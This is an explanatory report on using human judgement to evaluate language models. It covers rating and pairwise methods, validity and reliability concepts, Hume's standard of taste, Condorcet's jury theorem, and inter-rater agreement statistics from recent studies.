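# Human judgement as a benchmark for the quality of language models

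## What it means to use human judgement as a benchmark

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request, or prompt. Developers and buyers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed procedures for scoring them. Many benchmarks are sets of questions with known answers, which a computer can mark. But people also ask models for letters of complaint, summaries, advice and verse, which have no answer key. The usual way to score such work is to show it to people and record their judgements, which are called human feedback. Developers also use human feedback to train models. This report is about scoring, but research on training is often relevant because the judges and the questions are much the same.

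The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a website where visitors see two models' answers side by side and vote for one. Its operators turn the votes into a public ranking. According to *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), they intend the ranking to reflect "real-world human utility". Academic benchmarks use human judgement much less. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 13.0% used human ratings for at least part of the score, and 1.8% used only human ratings. By comparison, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching against a stored answer.

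### Four forms of human feedback

Suppose someone writes that their father takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and asks whether he can have ibuprofen for a headache. Model A replies in two plain sentences that he should avoid it because the combination raises the risk of bleeding, and that paracetamol is the usual alternative. Model B gives a long, warm answer in neat bullet points, but it wrongly states that a small dose with food is fine.

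In **rating**, a judge gives each answer a number, say from 1 to 6, and a model's score is its average over many prompts and judges. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) collected 776 evaluations of seven speech-based systems this way, using five separate 6-point scales. Every system scored higher on understanding the speaker than on overall satisfaction.

In a **pairwise preference** test, the judge picks the better of two answers. For *VibeVideoBench* (2026), which compares AI systems that make videos by writing code, judges watched two videos and chose the one that "better matches the prompt and is better overall", or answered "tie" or "both bad". The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry score for each system, where the gap between two scores predicts how often one system beats the other. They used only the votes that picked a winner, so the scores rank the systems but don't show whether any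 of them is good.

In **error marking**, the judge flags the sentence about the small dose as a factual error, and a model's score is its number of errors per answer, perhaps weighted by severity. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), annotators marked several types of error separately from an overall score, which let the researchers estimate how much each type counted towards that score.

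**Grading against a list of criteria.** Before seeing any answers, someone writes down what a good one must contain: the bleeding risk, a safer painkiller, and a warning about headaches that need urgent care. The judge ticks off the items each answer contains, and the score is the share of points earned. Model A gets two out of three and Model B gets none.

Ratings and direct comparisons can give different results on the same answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found pairs in which the answer with the higher rating lost the direct comparison. When annotators were asked to explain their comparisons, they focused on the differences between the two answers. People also use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, one annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores at the ends of the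 scale ranged from 10% to 81%. The study's annotators came closer to the group's ranking when they chose between pairs (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they gave ratings (0.71 to 0.87). However, a choice does not record how large the difference was.

### Three roles for a human judgement

Whichever form it comes from, the score still needs an interpretation, and three are common.

People's judgement may *define* the quality being measured. If the aim is a birthday poem that the recipient enjoys, the poem succeeds if and only if they enjoy it. We then need evidence that the judges are the people whose enjoyment matters, that they understand the question in the same way, and that they would give much the same answer next week. Economists have long needed such evidence, for instance when they ask households what cleaner rivers are worth to them. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander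 and Kling (2026) set out the checks economists use in place of an answer key: whether the question is clear, whether people give similar answers when asked again, and whether the answers change with the things that should affect them. They applied the checks to language models' advice about a water-quality tax. Coherent answers could still be incorrect, since the two newest of six models passed every test of economic logic that could be scored, yet valued the improvements at roughly four and six times what households had.

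A judgement may instead be *evidence* of a quality that exists whether or not anybody notices it. For example, taking ibuprofen with warfarin is unsafe even if nine out of ten judges prefer a model's answer that says it is safe. Relying on judgements as evidence requires comparing them with an independent check, using the same kind of judge on the same kind of question.

Or the judgement may *predict* which product people will choose. A company deciding which model to put in its app may care about little else. It needs votes to match later behaviour, such as subscriptions and renewals, among people who resemble its customers. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's voting site for language models, comes close to this reading. The site's leaderboard is meant to reflect users' relative preferences "rather than task-specific performance", though voting on a free website is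 still quite different from buying a product. Its creators do not offer the leaderboard as a formal benchmark, and they warn that the choice of prompts and the kind of people who take part both affect the result.

Writers on evaluation often don't say what role human judgement plays. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) calls human evaluation "the natural ground truth", and *Putting HUMANS first* calls human rankings the "gold standard". Both phrases are reasonable if the quality being measured is how an answer or a conversation strikes people, but using them for accuracy requires showing that people judge accuracy correctly. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) say in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that neither human judgement nor automated measures provide an objective ground truth for a model's accuracy. LMArena's ranking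 is supposed to reflect "utility", which could mean that people like an answer or that it benefits them, and each meaning requires different evidence.

### Construct, reliability, criterion and validity

Psychologists and educational testers worked out a vocabulary for these problems long before language models existed. The British driving test shows how it works.

The *construct* is the quality that a measure is meant to capture but that nobody can observe directly. In a driving test, it is the ability to drive safely. The examiner observes only a single drive and records faults in 48 categories. A candidate fails for one serious or dangerous fault, or for more than 15 minor ones.

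*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. Baughan and Sexton reported in *Driving Tests* (2001) that of 366 learners who took the driving test twice within a few days, 64% got the same result both times. But with the pass rates in that study, two unrelated results would match about 52% of the time. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, comes to about 0.25.

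The examiners were probably not to blame, since two of them in the same car nearly always agreed. The candidates varied. Baughan and Sexton illustrate this with a simple model in which a learner makes serious faults at random, λ of them per test on average, and a single one means failure. The learner then passes with probability e^(−λ), and two tests agree with probability

e^(−2λ) + (1 − e^(−λ))².

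Suppose a learner driver fails a test by making even one serious fault, and the number of faults per test follows a Poisson distribution. A learner who averages one serious fault per test then has only a 53% chance of getting the same result on two tests. The chance is 83% for a learner who averages a tenth of a fault and 90% for one who averages three. A language model can likewise answer one prompt well and the next one badly, so a ranking based on a few prompts may be unstable even when the judges agree perfectly.

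A *criterion* is an independent measure used to check the score. For driving, accidents are the obvious criterion. Baughan and Sexton studied about 30,000 people who had passed the test, matching their test records with their reported accidents over the next six months. Minor faults on the test were unrelated to accidents among men and only weakly related among women. But the drivers with many faults also drove less, and less often at night. After the researchers allowed for age, mileage and night driving, drivers with more faults did have more accidents. A criterion therefore needs as much care as the score. Later evidence raises another problem for the test. Smith, Christmas and colleagues (2025) note in *Equality in the driving test* that men pass the practical test more often than women, by around five percentage points, but have a higher risk of injury collisions in their early driving.

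*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score in a given way for a given use. The American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* applies the term to the interpretation and use, and rejects calling a test simply "valid". For example, Baughan and Sexton argue that the driving test could improve road safety by making learners practise, even if it were poor at identifying which candidates are safe. Validity suffers when a measure misses part of its construct or picks up something else, called a *confounder*. Smith and colleagues found that women are more likely than men to report failing because of nerves. If nerves on the day have little to do with driving afterwards, they are a confounder. In the warfarin example, the neat bullet points could also be a confounder.

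### From a loose idea to a number

A long way separates an idea like "safe driving" or "a good answer" from a score. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divide it into four levels, following a framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier drew up for political science:

1. the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a word;
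2. the systematized concept, an explicit definition that ties the word to things one can observe;
3. the measurement instruments, such as instructions for judges, scoring rules and formulas for combining scores;
4. the measurements themselves.

Their running example is text that demeans social groups. At the first level, this covers any group and any sense of "demeaning". To reach the second level, the researchers choose particular groups, list patterns of language such as likening people to animals or to a disease, and use the number of such patterns in a text as the measure. They choose the annotators and write the guidelines only after that. Because the definition is explicit, outsiders can dispute it. Someone who knows nothing about software could point out that the list leaves out slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational".

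The question "Which answer is better?" goes directly from the first level to the third. It doesn't define "better", so each judge uses their own definition. One reader of the warfarin answers looks for correct advice, another for kindness towards a worried family. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make the same point about "helpful" in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*: one annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Asking the same annotators again would not expose the problem, because each may be consistent. Wallach and colleagues find the same gap in two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, whose crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

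A vague question can be defended if the purpose is to predict what customers will choose. Customers also have private ideas of "better", so imposing a definition on the judges could make the prediction worse. Evaluators then need to define the customers and their prompts. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) extends the four levels in this direction by asking evaluators to specify the concept, the amount, the instances and the population. For example, they could measure the share of votes (amount) that a model's answers (instances) win for being preferred (concept) in everyday use by French speakers (population). A vague question can also produce orderly results. In *VibeVideoBench*, the human ranking of nine systems correlated at 0.98 with the ranking from the judge panels that the study set out to check.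 This suggests that both methods measure the same thing, but doesn't show what it is. The nine evaluators in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* had more specific instructions, which named fluency, coherence and local structure.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for *construct validity*, the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the quality it stands for. They found that 78.2% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, typically for qualities such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. The review itself relied on human judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52, so even specialists with a codebook often interpreted a paper differently.

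### How judgements vary by domain

Wallach and colleagues insist that an instrument supported by good evidence in one setting needs new evidence in another. A change of domain can alter the criteria for human feedback, the judges' ability to spot errors, the influence of personal taste, and how much the judges agree.

The tasks differ most visibly in their criteria. Good advice about warfarin is accurate and leaves the reader knowing what to do. A sorting function, which puts a list in order, has to work for every list, including an empty one and one with repeated entries. Programmers then care about its speed and readability. Hardly anyone would judge a poem by these standards. A good measure should reflect these differences, but a single "quality" score pooled from all three tasks averages measurements of different things.

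Judges can miss errors. A reader without medical training may find Model B's answer reassuring and be unable to tell that it is dangerous. A bug that makes a sorting function drop repeated entries is also easy to miss when reading the code, but anybody can run the code on a list with repeats and check the output. A poem can contain few errors of this kind, apart from formal ones such as a sonnet with thirteen lines. Missed errors threaten validity whenever the score is meant to measure correctness or safety, and adding judges doesn't help if they all miss the same one. When the score is meant to predict customers' choices, however, it should reflect the judges' oversights, because customers will miss the same errors.

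Two experienced readers can prefer different poems without either being mistaken, so a measure of quality should show their disagreement. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark designers to describe their raters and report the spread of ratings rather than a single score. Taste also has some place in the medical case, since a frightened reader may do better with a gentle tone, but it becomes a confounder when raters give it more weight than the drug interaction.

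Agreement between judges is hard to interpret by itself. A split vote on two poems may reflect real differences in taste, but on the warfarin question it more likely means that some judges missed the error or understood "better" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a different response to each cause of disagreement. They suggest preserving real differences in values, rewriting the question if people read it differently, and giving little or no weight to answers from people who had no preference, as with two routine greetings. Judges can also agree and be wrong, since reliability does not imply validity, as Baltes and colleagues warn. For example, ten lay judges might all prefer Model B's answer to the warfarin question even though it could put the father in hospital.

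## The argument for human judgement as the standard of quality

A defender of human judgement can argue from four premises:

1. Text written for people is good partly because of how it serves them.
2. People can judge open-ended work that has no reference answer, meaning a stored example of a good answer.
3. People change their criteria to suit the task without instructions, so variation by domain is an advantage.
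4. Individual errors cancel when researchers combine many judgements.

Premise 1 gives the reason human judgement should matter. Premises 2 to 4 are claims about how well people judge quality, and evidence could refute any of them.

### Premise 1: text is good partly because of how it serves people

A bedtime story that bores every child is a bad bedtime story, however well constructed. Philosophers call a property *response-dependent* if it depends on how people respond, and their usual example is colour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* includes Mark Johnston's definition, on which a thing has such a property if and only if it is disposed to produce a certain response in certain people under certain conditions. On this view, a tomato is red if it is disposed to look red to people with normal sight in good light. It is still red in a dark cupboard,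 and a colour-blind cook who thinks it is brown is mistaken. Shape is different, because a square table would be square however it looked.

Anyone who thinks the quality of a text is response-dependent has to specify the response, the people and the conditions. On a public voting site, the response is a click, the people are whoever visits, and the conditions are whatever time and attention they choose to give. Other choices could produce a different ranking.

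Even if people always preferred the better answer, we could still ask whether it is better because they prefer it or they prefer it because it is better. Socrates asks the same question about piety in Plato's *Euthyphro*, after he and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others. A birthday poem is good because its reader enjoys it, but readers presumably prefer the correct advice about warfarin because it is correct. Premise 1 includes the word "partly" to allow for both cases.

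Readers can also respond badly to good work. In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, David Hume accepted that beauty exists only in the mind, but denied that all tastes are equally good. He argued that nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby alongside Milton. He compared poor critics to a man with a fever, who wouldn't trust his own palate. For Hume, a good critic has sound sense, a delicate taste, practice, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. The "joint verdict" of such critics is his standard of taste.

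Hume retold a story from *Don Quixote* to explain delicacy. Two men taste wine from a large cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. The men's enjoyment was a matter of taste, but each had also detected something that was really in the cask.

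Hume also set conditions for how critics should read. They should read a work more than once, because showy writing can please at first but soon become tiresome. They should also put themselves in the position of the intended audience, so a judge of the warfarin answers should imagine being the worried son or daughter who asked.

An obvious worry is that this standard is circular, because it defines good critics as people who like good work and good work as whatever they like. Hume replied that whether someone has practice or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit similarly require us to specify the favourable conditions independently of people's responses. Evaluators could do this by planting errors in some practice answers and choosing the judges who find them, before looking at which models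 those judges prefer.

This reply preserves the premise but changes the standard to what careful and knowledgeable readers would say, and votes from hurried visitors are only evidence of that. Ordinary readers still matter when they are the audience, but a vote cast without knowing about the bleeding risk doesn't show what they would choose if they knew. Hume also allowed that some differences between readers are blameless. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and there is no standard for deciding between them. In such cases, an evaluator can only report which readers like what.

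### Premise 2: people can judge work that has no reference answer

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers have long tried to score text by comparing it with a human-written reference. BLEU, a 2002 measure for translation, counts how many of a text's words and two- to four-word sequences also appear in the reference. ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for summaries, also measures overlap. If the reference is "He should not take ibuprofen with warfarin", every word of the dangerous answer "He should take ibuprofen with warfarin" appears in it, while the safe answer "No, the combination can cause bleeding" shares no words with it.

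In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (natural language generation), Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) tested 21 automatic measures, including BLEU and ROUGE, on 2,460 outputs from three systems that wrote sentences about hotels and restaurants. Three crowdworkers rated each output for informativeness, naturalness and quality. No measure correlated even moderately with their ratings of individual outputs. The highest positive correlation was 0.33, for the number of words per sentence. One system wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", where the reference was "the donatello has internet". Crowdworkers typically rated this output 6 out of 6, but the word-overlap measures averaged 1.4 when converted to the same scale. Automatic measures were better at finding bad sentences than at separating fair ones from good ones, and more reliable for a system's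 average than for single sentences.

Word-overlap metrics still agree poorly with human judgement when applied to newer models. In *BALSAM*, Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues (2025) collected 16,764 human judgements of 22 language models' answers in Arabic. The average correlation with the judges' scores was 0.111 for ROUGE and 0.134 for BLEU. For creative writing, the correlations were negative, at −0.509 and −0.613. The model with the highest automatic score ranked 18th in the human evaluation. It wrote very short answers, which exactly matched one-word references such as "Paris", while other models lost marks for putting the same answer in a sentence.

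In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) also found only a weak correlation between automatic metrics and expert judgement of business advice. Experts graded six recent models on 413 problems from their own careers. On 32 problems with an expert-written reference, the correlation with the experts' scores was 0.27 for BLEU and 0.37 for ROUGE. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest BLEU score, although the experts rated it third.

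Measures that compare meaning instead of words have a related weakness, in that their scores can be nearly the same for different models. *RECOM* (2026) tested one such measure on open-ended questions from Reddit. The measure's scores for real and random answers differed by more than two standard deviations, but its scores for different models differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

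None of this proves that people judge well. Each comparison with human ratings treats the ratings as correct, so a low correlation could in principle be the judges' fault. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) cautions that weak correlations between methods don't necessarily make any of them invalid. But anyone can check the cases where the scores diverge. The sentence about the Donatello is clumsy but correct, and "The capital of France is Paris" is as true as "Paris". The people were right in these cases, though judging better than a word count doesn't show that someone can evaluate a tax plan. People are also no longer the only alternative to word counts. LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers, match human ratings much more closely than word counts do.

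Better evidence for premise 2 comes from a smaller test within the business study. For 33 of the problems, Arnal and colleagues asked the expert who had set the problem to write an ideal answer, then mixed it in with the six models' answers without labels. Other experts put the human answer first in 74% of their rankings, compared with 14% expected by chance. They seem to have recognised professional work. However, they were also grading every answer against a checklist by the expert who wrote the human answer, which may have helped it rank first.

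Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that developers need human judgements wherever end users have to agree with a system's decisions, such as when it detects toxic comments or picks out the main points of a text. If the members of a forum think that a filter removes harmless jokes and leaves insults, it is a bad filter for that forum, whatever its score on another test. The argument doesn't extend to uses such as medical advice, where a patient's agreement doesn't make the advice safe.

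### Premise 3: people adapt their criteria to the task

Hume thought that critics have to keep in mind the purpose of each kind of writing: oratory should persuade, history should instruct and poetry should please. Most readers seem to judge writing by its purpose without effort. They don't mark down a sonnet for lacking a source, for example. Programmers, too, may reject code they find hard to read, even if it passes its tests. Writing separate rules for every task would take a great deal of work, and a designer would probably forget some.

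Detailed rules can also make judgements worse. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who sorted television programmes by type of violence. After much work, the researchers got their coders to agree, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime. Few viewers would accept that. Kraus and Kroll conclude that for subjective tasks, judges should rely on "primitive concepts", which most people understand but find hard to define.

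This advice conflicts with that of Wallach and colleagues, who want an explicit definition before anyone collects a judgement. The television story shows that a bad definition can do harm, but it doesn't show that judges do well without one. If a judge prefers an answer and gives no reason, nobody knows whether the judge adapted to the task or just liked the bullet points. Two judges may also adapt differently. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that an engineer fixing live software and a student learning to program want different explanations of the same code. The premise therefore depends on judges knowing what the task is and who it is for, which a stranger reading somebody else's prompt has to guess.

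Researchers can check part of this by collecting reasons alongside preferences. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts ranked research reports by overall preference. Most automatic scores for particular qualities were almost unrelated to these rankings, but scores for citation quality were more closely related. This suggests that the experts considered citations even when asked about overall preference, as one would hope for a research report.

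Arnal and colleagues compared each expert's preference ranking of the models with rankings calculated from the same expert's other marks, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.77 for marks on five general qualities, such as reasoning and practicality, and 0.67 for the checklist. The experts' preferences were therefore closely related to criteria they could state. But the experts may have ranked the answers with those criteria fresh in mind, or marked their favourites generously on everything. Each study also covered only one type of task. In a direct test, the same people would judge answers to several types of task, and researchers would check whether the importance of accuracy, length and style changes as it should.

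### Premise 4: errors cancel when researchers combine many judgements

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem about juries. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each juror is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, a larger jury is more likely to reach the correct answer by majority vote, and the probability approaches 1 as the jury grows. This is because the share of correct votes settles near *p*, which is above one half, as more jurors vote.

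With three judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which adds up to about 65%. For 101 judges, we add the probabilities of 51 or more correct votes:

P(majority right) = Σ C(101, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for *k* = 51 to 101.

Here C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* judges are right. The result is about 98%, so individuals who do only slightly better than chance can form a very accurate jury.

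Now suppose the judges compare both answers to the warfarin question, and Model B's confident tone makes every judge a little more likely to choose it. If each judge is right 45% of the time, the majority of 101 judges is right only about 16% of the time, because combining votes amplifies the errors judges share even as it removes independent ones. The last column of the table covers a more realistic mixture, in which judges are right 60% of the time on four-fifths of the prompts and 45% on the misleading fifth.

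| Number of judges | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 45% of the time | Mixture of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 57% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% | 81% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 80% |

In the mixture, going from 101 judges to 1,001 slightly lowers accuracy, because the larger crowd is almost certain to get the misleading prompts wrong, while the smaller one sometimes gets them right by luck. As the crowd grows further, its accuracy settles at 80%, the share of prompts that aren't misleading.

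Keeping judges apart doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) distinguishes between votes that don't influence each other and votes that are statistically independent. People who never meet can still make the same mistake because they have the same evidence, the same education or the same distractions. Judges of language models always share at least the pair of answers they are reading, and experiments that change only an answer's style find shared biases.

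The same problem affects ratings. If everyone overrates long answers by half a point on a six-point scale, and individual ratings vary randomly by about one point, averaging 100 independent ratings cuts the random error to about a tenth of a point but leaves the half-point bias unchanged.

A defender of large votes can reply that a shared bias reverses the majority only if it pushes the typical judge below 50% accuracy. If it lowers each judge from 60% to 55%, the majority of 101 is still right about 84% of the time. A preference for long answers also does no harm when the two answers are equally long. Evaluators can reduce shared errors by recruiting judges with different knowledge, or by giving judges a way to check the facts. Whether the remaining bias is small enough is an empirical question, and it may be small enough for questions about recipes but not for those about drug interactions.

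Condorcet's theorem also requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, and in matters of taste, such as which of two good poems is better, there may not be one. Kraus and Kroll warn that taking the majority's label as the truth assumes a single right answer. Gârbacea describes a group in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications. A model trained on their average preference will serve the 60% and suit the others badly, and the averaging hasn't cancelled any errors, because the minority's votes weren't mistakes.

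Combining votes is still useful here as a survey. If 60 or 61 out of 101 randomly chosen readers prefer a poem, the share in the whole population is probably within about ten percentage points of 60%. A larger sample narrows the margin, as long as it resembles the population. The result is a fact about readers and should be reported as a share, including the size of the minority. Hume's standard lies somewhere between a survey and a jury. If quality is what careful and practised critics would say it is, then less careful judges can be right or wrong about it, and Condorcet's theorem can apply to them.

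### What the argument establishes

If all four premises hold for a domain, then the combined judgement of suitable readers who have enough time and information is a good standard there. That judgement would settle which model writes the more enjoyable birthday poems, and it would be strong evidence about accuracy wherever most judges can recognise an error. The argument doesn't show that quick votes from self-selected visitors are just as good. Even if it works for poems, it may not work for medical advice, because premises 2 and 4 could hold for one and fail for the other.

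Premise 1 is mainly a matter of argument, although evaluators have to decide whose responses count. The other premises need evidence from each domain. For premise 2, researchers can compare people's choices with independent checks such as correct answers and completed tasks. For premise 3, they need to find out which features of an answer change people's choices, and whether those features are the right ones for the task. For premise 4, they mainly need to measure how often judges make the same mistake. Agreement between judges isn't enough to measure this, because judges also agree when they make the same mistake.

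## Agreement studies: whether judges agree with each other and with themselves

Researchers who collect human judgements often report how much the judges agreed, as an estimate of reliability. A benchmark whose ranking changed with every new group of judges would be of little use, even for predicting what customers will choose. But agreement figures are easy to misread and difficult to compare across domains.

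### How kappa works

Some agreement is luck. Two people who choose between two answers by tossing coins will agree half the time. Kappa measures how far judges get from that level towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, provide a large example. They were working on systems that search the web and write long reports. Sixteen people with at least a master's degree read pairs of reports on the same question and picked the one they preferred overall, bearing in mind usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit with the question. Three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two who judged the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and chance agreement was about 50%, so

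κ = (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.428.

The judges' agreement was therefore 43% of the way from chance to perfect. All three chose the same report for 57.8% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected if each had chosen at random. Researchers often call a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate", following a scale Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, but whether moderate agreement is enough depends on what the judgements are used for.

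Kappa varied by topic. It was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. Lv and colleagues suggest that law and science are easier to verify, while the arts and daily life are inherently subjective. If chance agreement was 50% for every topic, the gap in raw agreement was smaller, with two judges agreeing on about 75% of the pairs on law and 67% of those on the arts.

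This is an unusually clean comparison of domains because one pool of people answered the same question about every topic. However, the judges rotated between questions, so someone with a master's degree in another subject could have judged a report on law as a lay judge. The pairs on the arts were also research reports, so their kappa doesn't show how far people agree about poems or paintings.

The two reports in each pair were also hard to tell apart in quality. Human reviewers and a language model had already removed reports with obvious factual errors, muddled citations or shallow content, and kept the best two for each question. The judges would probably have agreed more about two reports picked at random.

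Very different judges can also have the same kappa. Suppose one report in each pair really is better, and each judge independently picks it with probability *p*. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Kappa then equals (2*p* − 1)², so a kappa of 0.428 means each judge is right 83% of the time.

Suppose instead that 43% of the pairs have an obvious winner, which every judge picks, and that the judges toss coins over the other 57%. They would still agree 0.428 + 0.572 × 0.5 = 71.4% of the time. The share of unanimous verdicts would also be the same, so three judgements per pair can't distinguish fallible judges from coin-tossers. Ten judgements per pair could, because fallible judges would typically split about eight to two, while coin-tossers would be unanimous on many pairs and split almost evenly on many others.

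The difference affects what Lv and colleagues can conclude. They trained a model to write scoring criteria for each question, and scores based on its criteria picked the majority's favourite in 65.68% of new pairs. They treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any such method, and conclude that theirs is close to it. That is right if the judges were choosing at random on the harder pairs. But if each judge picked the better report 83% of the time, the majority of three would be right 92% of the time. A perfect scoring method would then match the majority 92% of the time, and theirs would be well below that limit.

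### Agreement in single domains

Several recent studies measured agreement among professionals in the same field. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) had ten physicians mark five models' answers to 200 questions from a flashcard set for medical students. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) had two clinicians score 100 answers about cancer treatment. Some answers compared two treatments, and others recommended a treatment without a prompt to compare.

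In *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (Kawai, Sakashita and colleagues, 2026), seven models wrote explanations of 23 pathology reports for a newly arrived junior doctor, and five pathologists and three clinicians rated the explanations. In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), two specialists with doctorates in tax law scored a model's summaries of the reasoning in Italian tax-court decisions.

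| Study | What people judged | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Which research report is better | Choice of two | Fleiss' kappa 0.428 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Whether a clinical answer is correct | Correct or incorrect | Cohen's kappa 0.612 |
| Thede and colleagues | Comparisons of two treatments | 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa 0.76 |
| Thede and colleagues | Open treatment recommendations | 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa 0.57 |
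| Kawai and colleagues | Explanatory text, rated by pathologists | 1 to 5 | Intraclass correlation at most 0.138 |
| Kawai and colleagues | Explanatory text, rated by clinicians | 1 to 5 | Intraclass correlation at most 0.226 |
| Piccioli and colleagues | Summaries of a court's reasoning | 1 to 5 | Gwet's AC2 0.98 |

The statistics in the table treat disagreement differently, which is one reason not to read it as a ranking of domains from tax law at the top to pathology at the bottom. Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement as equally serious. The weighted kappa in the cancer study squares the distance between two scores, so a one-point difference counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point one.

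The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items, as opposed to differences between raters and random error. It rises when researchers average several raters. If one rater's value is *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

For five pathologists and *r* = 0.138, this gives 0.444, the figure Kawai and colleagues report for their average. By the same formula, they would have needed 25 pathologists to reach 0.8.

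Chance agreement also depends on how often judges use each label. The physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, the weakest model, and on 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. Yet kappa was lower for the 4B model (0.618) than for the 27B model (0.656). Only 13.6% of the 4B model's answers were judged correct by most physicians, and two people who both mark nearly every answer as wrong will often agree by chance. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 71% for the 4B model and 50% for the 27B model.

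Kappa becomes very unstable when nearly every item gets the same score. The two tax specialists gave the model's account of the court's reasoning average scores of 4.93 and 4.82 out of 5, and their scores were identical for 89.3% of the 28 legal issues. Suppose two judges each give 26 items a 5 and two items a 4. Kappa is 1 if they give the lower score to the same two items, 0.46 if only one of those items is the same, and −0.08 if neither is, even though they still agree on 24 of the 28 items in the last case.

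Piccioli and colleagues therefore preferred Gwet's AC2, which stays stable in such cases. Their value of 0.98 shows that two specialists both thought the summaries were very good. But it can't show whether they would agree about which summaries were bad, because hardly any were.

The pathologists had the same problem, even though their scores were not high. Kawai and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each model, so the raters had to distinguish between 23 explanations from the same model. If one model's explanations are all of similar quality, most of the variation in scores will come from the raters, however careful they are.

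The judges also had different amounts of help. The physicians worked independently but could see the flashcard's own answer. They could also abstain, and the kappa calculation excluded those cases. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, so kappa partly measures agreement on cases where physicians felt confident. The tax specialists had written their guidelines together and practised on 20 other decisions. The pathologists had a five-point scale that combined medical errors with the need for rewriting.

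Agreement scores also depend on who is compared with whom. The average kappa was 0.612 between two physicians but 0.709 between one physician and the majority view of the other nine, because a majority view is steadier than any one person's. The best LLM judge in the study, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.694 against the majority view of all ten. The like-for-like comparison is with 0.709, which puts the model slightly behind the physicians. Comparing its score with 0.612 would wrongly suggest that it had beaten them.

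Comparisons within a study avoid most of these problems. The same ten physicians agreed far less when they rated each question as easy, medium or hard than when they rated correctness. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that allows for missing ratings, was 0.208 for difficulty and 0.598 for correctness. A physician may find a question hard because it falls outside their specialty, so there is no reason to expect a neurologist and a paediatrician to agree about difficulty.

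The two cancer clinicians likewise agreed more about treatment comparisons than about open recommendations. Thede and colleagues found that many of the clinicians' disagreements involved recommendations for which several answers were reasonable. The clinicians agreed only 62% of the time even on which treatment a recommendation favoured.

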